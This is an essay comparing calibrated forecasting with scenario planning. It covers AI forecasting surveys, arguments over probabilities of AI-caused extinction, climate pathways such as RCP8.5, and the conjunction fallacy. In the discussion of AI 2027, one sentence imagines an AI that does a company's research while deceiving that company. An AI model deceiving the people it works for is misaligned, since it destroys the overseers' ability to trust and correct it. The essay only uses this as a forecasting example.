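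Many people in the industry also told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. This forecast doesn't seem to have come from the exercises. Its deadline is October 2027, but it has no probability and no definition of "major", so even then people may disagree about whether it was right.

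## The view that calibrated probabilities should come first

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who held his first forecasting tournament in 1984, thinks public debate is full of predictions that people rarely learn from because nobody can show that they failed. For example, some people in the AI industry expect a "major event" by October 2027. They could say they were right if a cyberattack closed one city's banks for a day, and if nothing happened, they could say that it nearly did.

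### The argument from scoring

In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. They also describe two common excuses for a failed prediction, that the event almost happened or that it will still happen later. A forecaster who gave a probability and a deadline can make the same excuses, but the excuses don't change the score.

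Other words are hardly better. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes an exercise in which 23 NATO analysts assigned numbers to such phrases, and their numbers for "probable" ranged from 30% to 80%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how, in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

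Friedman and colleagues also tested whether vague language loses information. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world politics and rounded each probability to the categories officials use, such as the seven verbal grades of the American intelligence agencies. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters knew more than those words could express. "Plausible" is coarser still, because it sorts futures into only two groups. It also lets scenario writers take credit for predicting a future that arrives, or say they only called it possible if it doesn't.

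Forecasters also argue that scoring helps people improve. In his first large study, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts were overconfident and barely beat simple statistical models. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five research teams competed for the best Brier score on questions such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team won. Its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10%, and a better way of combining the forecasts added 35%. The top 2% of forecasters, whom the team called superforecasters, stayed just as far ahead the following year, which luck would not explain.

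Larger data sets give similar results. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and found that events priced at a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, with a similar match at other probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

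### The arithmetic of detail

A longer story is also less likely to come true in full, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If ten steps are each 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, compared with the earlier figure of 11% for steps that are 80% likely. For a ten-step story to have an even chance, each step has to be about 93% likely.

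Each added detail lowers a scenario's probability, although experiments on the "conjunction fallacy" show that detail can make a story seem more likely. A reader who finds each of ten steps plausible will probably accept the ending too. A speaker in Reboot's *The future is constructed, not predicted* compares such narratives to the chains of cause and effect that students build in debating contests, and complains that the style makes the claims hard to evaluate.

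But multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the chance of that particular story, and its ending may be much more likely. Suppose a ten-step story with an 11% chance ends with AI doing all AI research. If other routes to the same ending have a combined chance of 40%, the ending has a 51% chance. A critic who multiplies the ten probabilities and concludes that the ending is improbable is also mistaken.

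Scenario writers can reasonably reply that a story stands for a family of similar futures, and that the names, the months and most of the incidents could change without affecting the point. If only three of the ten steps matter, and each is 80% likely, the chance that some future in the family occurs is 0.8³, or about 51%.

For this to work, the author has to state the family's boundary in advance. For a story like *AI 2027*, the boundary might be that, before 2029, an AI does a leading company's research without human help and the company finds evidence that the AI is deceiving it. People could give that a probability and score it later. Without a stated boundary, the author can widen the family afterwards until it includes whatever happened. A family that is very wide from the start doesn't help either, because "AI becomes much more important" is almost certain to come true and too vague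 for a government to plan with.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. In effect, this defines the scenario's family as every future in which similar events happen at a different speed. The family's boundary would then have to be a minimum speed, such as half the scenario's pace.

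Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose that planners keep writing stories about plausible futures and then judge how likely each one is. RAND and Metaculus have since turned a similar idea into a five-step procedure called *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*.

### How 421 people forecast AI in 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

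Most of the 421 forecasters came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The last column shows how many of these ranges contained it.

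| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
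| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The crowd's forecasts were almost exactly right on AI research tasks and mathematics, too high on software bugs, and 20 points too low on hacking. The hacking forecast was too low partly because some forecasters expected companies to keep quiet about high scores that would worry the public.

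The largest miss was revenue, which many forecasters expected to double or triple but which grew 4.8 times. The survey's starting value relied on an old figure for OpenAI, but even tripling the correct total for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. The same people expected three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be.

On average, 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would give. This is encouraging but weak evidence of calibration, because everyone forecast the same seven outcomes and only a little over a third of respondents gave usable ranges.

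The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but the average is a useful check on the impression that they did well by getting two out of three right.

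People who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 did about as well on the AI tests as people who expected it later, so even good scores for one year don't show which group is right about the next ten years.

### What the experts underestimated

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to lead, has run a larger project since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project's regular surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and the public. So far, AI progress has exceeded many of the panel's forecasts.

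In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so the test is noisy, but the median expert had expected that score to take five years.

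The same thing happened in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert thought AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

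AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. The panel's median expert in 2025 expected faster progress, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, the panel's forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. That score doesn't reflect how early the event came, because a yes-or-no question about 2040 is scored the same whether the event happens in 2026 or 2039.

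Superforecasters have done worse than AI experts on some of these questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts. Both groups were much too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters' low AI estimates did not simply reflect caution about technology.

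Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

So a good record of forecasting world politics is a poor guide to who will be right about AI. The forecasters can reply that their error is visible only because they wrote down numbers, and that they have begun to correct it. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their rating of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did.

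Forecasters also have a weaker record outside technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by extending technical trends, and that their political and cultural predictions mostly failed. The AI Digest survey only partly supports this. Its two worst misses were about the public and the market, but the crowd overestimated one and underestimated the other.

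Even careful surveys can misreport their numbers. One question asked the panel what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. These differ, because a person can be 60% sure that progress will be slow and also expect nearly all panellists to agree afterwards about how fast it was. After titotal complained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute corrected the wording but maintained that the mistake did not affect its main findings.

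Probabilities have become much cheaper to get. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that one of the main comparisons uses human forecasts from 2024. Alexander also worries that nobody knows how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Governments need answers to that kind of question when choosing an AI policy.

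### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using a probability of human extinction from AI to make policy, though they accept forecasts of test scores or economic effects. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons, and that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

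One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class, as an insurer does with car accidents. For extinction from AI, people have tried the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither helps predict whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though it has never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and politics.

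That leaves the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet they calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which forecaster was better.

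The reason is that stating *p* when the true probability is *q* worsens the expected score by (*p* − *q*)², which is less than 0.0001 when both numbers are below 1%. The trillion is somewhat misleading, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough, or about 800 if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%. A large tournament on rare events could therefore detect this error, but it wouldn't show whether skill at predicting rare floods or coups carries over to AI.

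The forecasts themselves give Narayanan and Kapoor more support. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The institute later found that accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on the long-run risks, so the scores don't show which group to believe. Tetlock accepts part of this. Replying to a similar attack from the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote that the tournaments were for questions with quick answers and that measuring extreme risks "never was the goal".

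### The forecasters' answer

Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. The two write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what range of estimates those policies cover. This is a fair point, because if nobody can justify a number for the risk, there is little basis for confidence that restrictions would raise it.

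She also values how probabilities change as news comes in. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers disagreed about whether an invasion was coming. Russia invaded on 24 February. But this is a single success, chosen afterwards, on the sort of question where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters have skill.

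A better argument for numbers comes from an error in Hickman's own essay. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance of happening. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" instead, nobody could have found the mistake.

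Forecasters can also ask about nearer and smaller events that bear on the larger risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Every objection that Narayanan and Kapoor raise applies to the 10% figure. Comparing the two figures is somewhat more useful, because it shows that experts expect speed to matter a lot, though it can't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same factor.

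Precise questions can also miss what people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a Metaculus forecast of 96% for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which defined parity by exam results. The panel had a similar problem in June 2026. Its experts had just given a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.

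Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the chance could be as low as one in six, if none of the unseen sides has a star, or as high as four in six, if they all do. Lohn calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher one "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

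He applies this to experts who put the chance of extinction from AI at 25%. One might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest against. Another might have reached 25% from almost no evidence. A government that hears from the second expert has much more reason to pay for research before it commits to a costly policy.

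## Whether plausibility can be judged without probability

Planners in the Shell tradition say they can tell whether a future is plausible without asking how likely it is. In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, wrote that they could find no sensible meaning for words such as "plausible" and "feasible" except how probable somebody thinks a future is. If Morgan and Keith are right, the British and OECD scenario sets contain unstated probability estimates that nobody can check.

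Planners have at least six ways of testing a story:

- consistency: whether all its parts could be true together
- a causal path: whether somebody can explain how the world would get there from today
- constraints: whether it needs more coal, electricity or time than there is
- precedent: whether anything similar has happened
- expert acceptance: whether people who know the subject take it seriously
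- relevance: whether it would matter to the people who will use it

A reader can reject a story without estimating its likelihood if it contradicts itself or breaks a known constraint, for example by having companies train AI next year on twice the world's electricity supply. But few stories fail so clearly, and many very unlikely futures would pass both tests. Requiring a causal path is an even weaker test, since a good writer can find one to almost any ending.

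An expert who won't take a scenario seriously usually thinks it is very unlikely, so expert acceptance is hard to separate from likelihood. Acceptance can also depend on what people want. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes NanoFutures, an American project to write plausible visions of a future with nanotechnology, find out which ones the public preferred, and refine them accordingly.

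Relevance has more to do with priorities than with likelihood. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility*, calls plausibility "a marker of what we consider worthwhile", because people don't want to waste time deliberating about implausible proposals. On this view, calling a future plausible is partly a recommendation to think about it.

### A ladder of precedents

The sustainability researcher Arnim Wiek and three colleagues tried in 2013 to define plausibility separately from probability. One of them, Keeler (2014), in *Quenching Our Thirst for Future Knowledge*, reprints the article. They call a scenario plausible if there is enough evidence that it could occur, and they rank the evidence for each of its elements from weakest to strongest:

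1. Theory or early warning signs suggest that it could happen.
2. It happened in the past, in different circumstances.
3. It is happening somewhere else, in different circumstances.
4. It is happening somewhere else, in similar circumstances.
5. It happened in the same place in the past, in similar circumstances.
6. It is already happening in the same place.

A single element with no support makes the whole scenario implausible. In a scenario about a particular place, most elements should reach at least level 4.

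The team tried this on "Phoenix Overwhelmed", a bleak scenario for the city of Phoenix in 2050. The extra heat that the city traps rises by 3 to 5 degrees Fahrenheit, which continues a trend that began in the 1970s, so this element reaches level 6. The city government also makes sustainability a high priority. Denver and Austin had done this but Phoenix had not, so this element reaches level 4. Every element reached at least level 4, and the team judged the scenario highly plausible. Two of the four authors had worked on the scenario, so this was a demonstration of the method more than an independent test.

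Wiek and his colleagues accept that a highly probable scenario is always plausible, but argue that an improbable one can be plausible too. Their example is Hurricane Sandy, which hit the American East Coast in 2012 and which long-term planners would have ignored if they had considered only likely futures. But planners who prepare for rare storms still take probability into account. A storm with a 1% chance of striking in any year has a 26% chance of striking at least once in thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰), which is a good reason to prepare for it.

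The levels also seem to measure likelihood roughly, because they rank futures by how closely they resemble past events, much as a forecaster does when counting similar cases. This puts unprecedented AI events at a disadvantage. AI progress stalled in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s, so a new stall has a precedent at level 2 or higher. An AI that designs its own successor without human help would have been at level 1. Anyone who used the ladder to choose scenarios would have had more support for a stall than for automated research, although the slow scenarios have matched events least well so far.

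### Checking consistency with cross-impact balance

Planners have made the consistency test more rigorous than the others. An early version, cross-impact analysis, still used probabilities. Millett (2009) describes the version he worked with at Battelle, an American research institute, in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* Experts chose up to 24 factors, gave every possible state of each factor a starting probability, and scored how the states affected one another. Software then used the scores to raise or lower the probabilities until each state either occurred or didn't.

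Cross-impact balance, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, scores how factors influence each other without assigning probabilities. An invented example has three factors: AI progress is fast or slow, investment in AI is high or low, and the rules on releasing AI are strict or loose. Experts score each influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours).

| If this is true | Effect on fast progress | Effect on high investment | Effect on strict rules |
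|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | – | +3 | +2 |
| Progress is slow | – | −2 | −1 |
| Investment is high | +2 | – | −1 |
| Investment is low | −3 | – | 0 |
| Rules are strict | −1 | −1 | – |
| Rules are loose | +1 | +1 | – |

Here, fast progress attracts investors and alarms governments, while high investment pays for lobbying against strict rules. Each factor has only two states, so anything that favours one state hinders the other equally, and a single number is enough.

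Next, for each of the eight combinations, the planner adds up the scores that each factor receives from the other two. A positive total favours fast progress, high investment or strict rules, and a negative total favours the opposite. If any factor's total favours the opposite of its state in the combination, the planner discards that combination.

| Combination | Total for fast progress | Total for high investment | Total for strict rules | Consistent? |
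|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, strict | +1 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Fast, high, loose | +3 | +4 | +1 | No |
| Fast, low, strict | −4 | +2 | +2 | No |
| Fast, low, loose | −2 | +4 | +2 | No |
| Slow, high, strict | +1 | −3 | −2 | No |
| Slow, high, loose | +3 | −1 | −2 | No |
| Slow, low, strict | −4 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Slow, low, loose | −2 | −1 | −1 | Yes |

For example, in "fast, high, loose", fast progress adds 2 to the total for strict rules and high investment subtracts 1, which leaves +1. This favours strict rules, but the combination has loose ones, so it is ruled out. Two combinations remain, a regulated boom and an unregulated slump.

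The scores cover only what would follow from each state, not which state is more likely. Someone who is 95% sure progress will stay fast could therefore agree on every number in the first table with someone who is 95% sure it will slow down.

A consistent combination is also not always more likely than a discarded one. "Fast, high, loose" failed by a single point, yet it is a fair description of the United States in late 2026. A low total means the combination is under pressure to change, but laws can take years to pass, so the world can stay in it for a long time. The result also depends heavily on the experts' judgement. If they had scored the effect of fast progress on strict rules as +1 instead of +2, the total would have been 0, and the method's usual rule for ties would have kept the combination.

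### Measuring surprise instead of belief

Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin traced the dispute over plausibility and probability to three older disagreements: whether to work with numbers or words, whether anyone can predict an uncertain future, and whether scenario planning is a science or an art. These disagreements explain why planners take sides, but they don't establish which side is right. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, thinks that in the mid-twentieth century the British economist G. L. S. Shackle provided a way to settle the question.

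Shackle proposed that people ask how surprised they would be if an outcome happened while they still saw the world as they do now. The scale of surprise runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to complete astonishment, for one that seems impossible. Shackle wrote to Michael Jefferson at Shell that his theory and Shell's scenarios had an "essential unity".

Shackle's main complaint about probabilities was that they have to add up to 100%. Suppose a planner gives three AI futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a colleague then thinks of a fourth that deserves 10%. The planner has to cut the first three, perhaps to 45%, 27% and 18%, although nothing has happened to make them seem less possible. On his scale of surprise, the first three can stay at zero and the fourth can be zero too.

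A forecaster would say that the cut is correct, because the first three numbers were wrongly set as if the list were complete. The forecaster could also have set aside 10% for "something else" from the start. Shackle replied that this only admits the list is incomplete, and that the numbers still have to change whenever someone identifies a new possibility within "something else". That is true, but changing one's numbers after learning something is not obviously a fault.

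The scale differs from probability in a more important way when a story has several steps. Under Shackle's rule, a story is as surprising as its most surprising step, with each step judged given the steps before it. A ten-step story can therefore have a surprise of zero, because none of its steps would surprise anyone, and still be very unlikely to come true in full.

Potential surprise is a different measure from probability, with its own arithmetic, and it fits how planners talk. They can call a long story plausible without believing that all of it will happen. But a ministry can't use the scale to decide how much to spend on preparing for each of four unsurprising futures, since one could be ten times as likely as another. And when people report surprise, they are probably relying on their sense of how likely the event was.

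### What people do with the word

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the word "plausible" makes people consider more extreme futures than the word "probable". The researchers recruited 264 university graduates online and showed them diagrams of the forces behind Covid deaths in England and house prices in Britain. Everyone saw the current figures and gave a high and a low figure for some months ahead. The researchers asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "probable" ones.

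For house prices, the average gap between the high and low figures was roughly £193,000 in the "surprising" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £76,000 in the "probable" group. For monthly Covid deaths, the gaps were about 25,000, 7,400 and 5,100, though a few very large answers inflated the "surprising" figure. The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was statistically significant for house prices but not for Covid deaths. Derbyshire and his colleagues conclude that "plausible" and "probable" have similar effects, and that planners who want to broaden people's thinking should ask for surprising outcomes.

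Asking for surprises does seem to work better, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from the word "plausible". The gaps in the "plausible" group were wider on average for both topics, and a study of this size could easily miss a small effect. In a questionnaire at the end, people in that group rated statements about what the word meant. Their answers about coherent causes and a compelling story formed one cluster, and their answers about likelihood and strong evidence formed another. People may have an idea of plausibility that is separate from likelihood but has little effect on the numbers they choose.

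The participants were also not planners, and they spent about twenty minutes alone at a computer, while scenario teams argue for days. Schmidt-Scheele (2020) notes in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!* that planners widely assume scenarios work only if they are plausible, but that little research exists on how users judge plausibility.

### Schneider's request for probabilities

Climate scientists had the same argument in public, and its consequences are easier to follow. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate-science body, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. A team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic developed them using six computer models and said it was not possible to assign a likelihood to any of them.

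In 2001 the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider asked experts to assign probabilities to climate scenarios. The IPCC (2007) later summarised his argument that if experts don't, decision-makers inevitably will, without experts' techniques for controlling well-known biases. A government deciding how high to build a sea wall has to treat some amounts of warming as more likely than others, even if it never states a probability.

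Other scientists soon did what Schneider feared. In July 2001, Wigley and Raper (2001) estimated a probability distribution for future warming by assuming that 35 of the IPCC's emissions scenarios were equally likely, because the IPCC had not assigned them probabilities. Webster and his colleagues objected that the IPCC had never intended this, and said Schneider had shown the dangers of leaving the probabilities out.

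Equal weights are not neutral, because the probability they give an outcome depends on how many scenarios the writers happened to produce about it. Suppose a set has four scenarios, three in which the world keeps burning fossil fuels and one in which it stops. Weighting the scenarios equally gives continued fossil fuel use a 75% chance, while weighting the two outcomes equally gives it 50%. A team could raise the probability assigned to any future just by writing another version of it. Millett says some planners tell managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely, and that advice has the same problem.

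Nakicenovic and his colleague Arnulf Grübler refused Schneider's request. They argued that emissions are a matter of deep uncertainty, because experts don't know or can't agree on how the system works, and that any probabilities might misrepresent what they knew. Scientists can check a climate model against past temperatures, but they have no similar record for the politics and technology of the next hundred years.

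Lempert, Nakicenovic and two colleagues (2004) developed the argument in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They warned that decision-makers would believe whichever experts' probabilities suited their own values and priorities, and that people tend to treat a published probability as a fact about the world. A government might then concentrate its money on the futures given high probabilities and leave itself exposed to the rest.

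Emissions are also difficult to forecast because they depend on what people do after reading the forecasts. If a panel gives high emissions a 70% chance and governments respond by closing coal plants, the forecast has helped make itself wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered this kind of behaviour largely impossible to predict, but still saw room for combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, such as the chance of high emissions if governments adopt no new policies. This would have met much of Schneider's request without anyone having to forecast government decisions.

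Grübler and Nakicenovic were right about how little anyone knew. But because they refused to give probabilities, people who knew less about the scenarios assigned probabilities in climate science instead.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the next set, four pathways for greenhouse gases that climate researchers published in 2011. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface that it produces by 2100. It was based on a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was near the top of the range of published no-policy scenarios.

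But RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so many scientists used it to show what would happen without such policy, and they and journalists called it "business as usual". It had no assigned probability, but the label and the lack of another pathway without climate policy led readers to treat one possible future without such policy as the expected one.

In *Nature* in January 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. That scenario has coal use rising about fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than some estimates of how much can be mined, and leads to nearly 5°C of warming. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C. They wanted scientists to say how likely each scenario was, and warned that exaggerating the likelihood of the worst outcomes could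 make people give up.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway later that year, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. This is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020. A stronger defence is that carbon escaping from thawing soils and other natural sources could push greenhouse gas concentrations higher than human emissions alone would. Researchers also use extreme pathways to test whether a dam or a power grid would survive, and to make the effects of warming stand out from natural variation in their models. These uses don't require RCP8.5 to be likely, so they don't justify calling it business as usual.

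Others objected to the probabilities. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a letter from that April, recommended looking for robust options and leaving room to change course. Researchers have still estimated likelihoods. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compared the emissions each pathway requires with probabilistic runs of four economic models and found the updated version of RCP8.5 unlikely in the second half of the century. The estimate depends on those models' assumptions, which is what Grübler and Nakicenovic had worried about, but critics can at least examine those assumptions.

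A group led by Detlef van Vuuren designed the newest scenario set for the next round of climate-model comparisons. The set still includes a high-emissions scenario, but with lower emissions than the old pathway. The group judged that emissions as high as the old pathway's had become implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

### A threshold for the weakest step

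Cheaper solar power makes RCP8.5 less likely without making it inconsistent or physically impossible, yet the designers responded by calling it implausible. The British government's science office similarly dropped its "AI Disappoints" scenario because AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint conclusively. In both cases, "plausible" implied an unstated minimum probability, and the scenario had fallen below it.

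The threshold can't apply to the whole story, however, because planners call many stories plausible even though they are very unlikely to come true in full. Planners seem to ask whether any important step is too unlikely given the steps before it, which is close to Shackle's rule. RCP8.5 failed this test because the coal use it assumed was too unlikely, no matter how carefully the rest of the story was built.

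Judging plausibility also means asking whether anyone can explain how a future would come about, which is a separate question from how probable it is. An explanation helps planners see what to watch for and where they could intervene. But it doesn't replace the threshold, since RCP8.5 had as good an explanation in 2020 as in 2011.

How likely a scenario must be to count as plausible depends on the stakes. A 1% chance that a new AI system will disable the power grid deserves a plan, while a 1% chance that it will be delivered slightly late does not. Two departments with different stakes in a scenario can therefore agree on how likely it is and still disagree about whether it is plausible.

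Millett reports that scenario teams can usually agree on which futures are plausible but rarely on their probabilities. Opponents of probabilities count this as an advantage, because agreement helps a team work together. But members can agree that a future is plausible and never discover that they disagree about how likely it is. Planners could reveal such disagreements without putting a number on every scenario by asking each member which step in a scenario is least likely, and how unlikely that step would have to be before they dropped the scenario.

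## Whether vivid scenarios distort belief about the future

Asking a team which step in a scenario is least likely works only if writing the scenario hasn't biased their judgment. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that imagining or explaining a future event tends to make it seem more likely, even without new evidence. If this also happens to readers of AI scenarios, the disclaimer "this is not a prediction" may accurately describe the author's intent but do little to stop readers from thinking the scenario is more likely.

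### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

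An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because any future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Yet the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. They also gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, but gave the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a probability of 0.36%.

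The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a woman whose description makes her sound like a political activist. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

A causal link between the events makes the mistake more common. In another question, 58% of 115 students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different man, and so could not help explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29%. Scenario writers work hard to give each event a cause, and each cause they add can make the story more convincing even though it makes the whole story less likely to come true.

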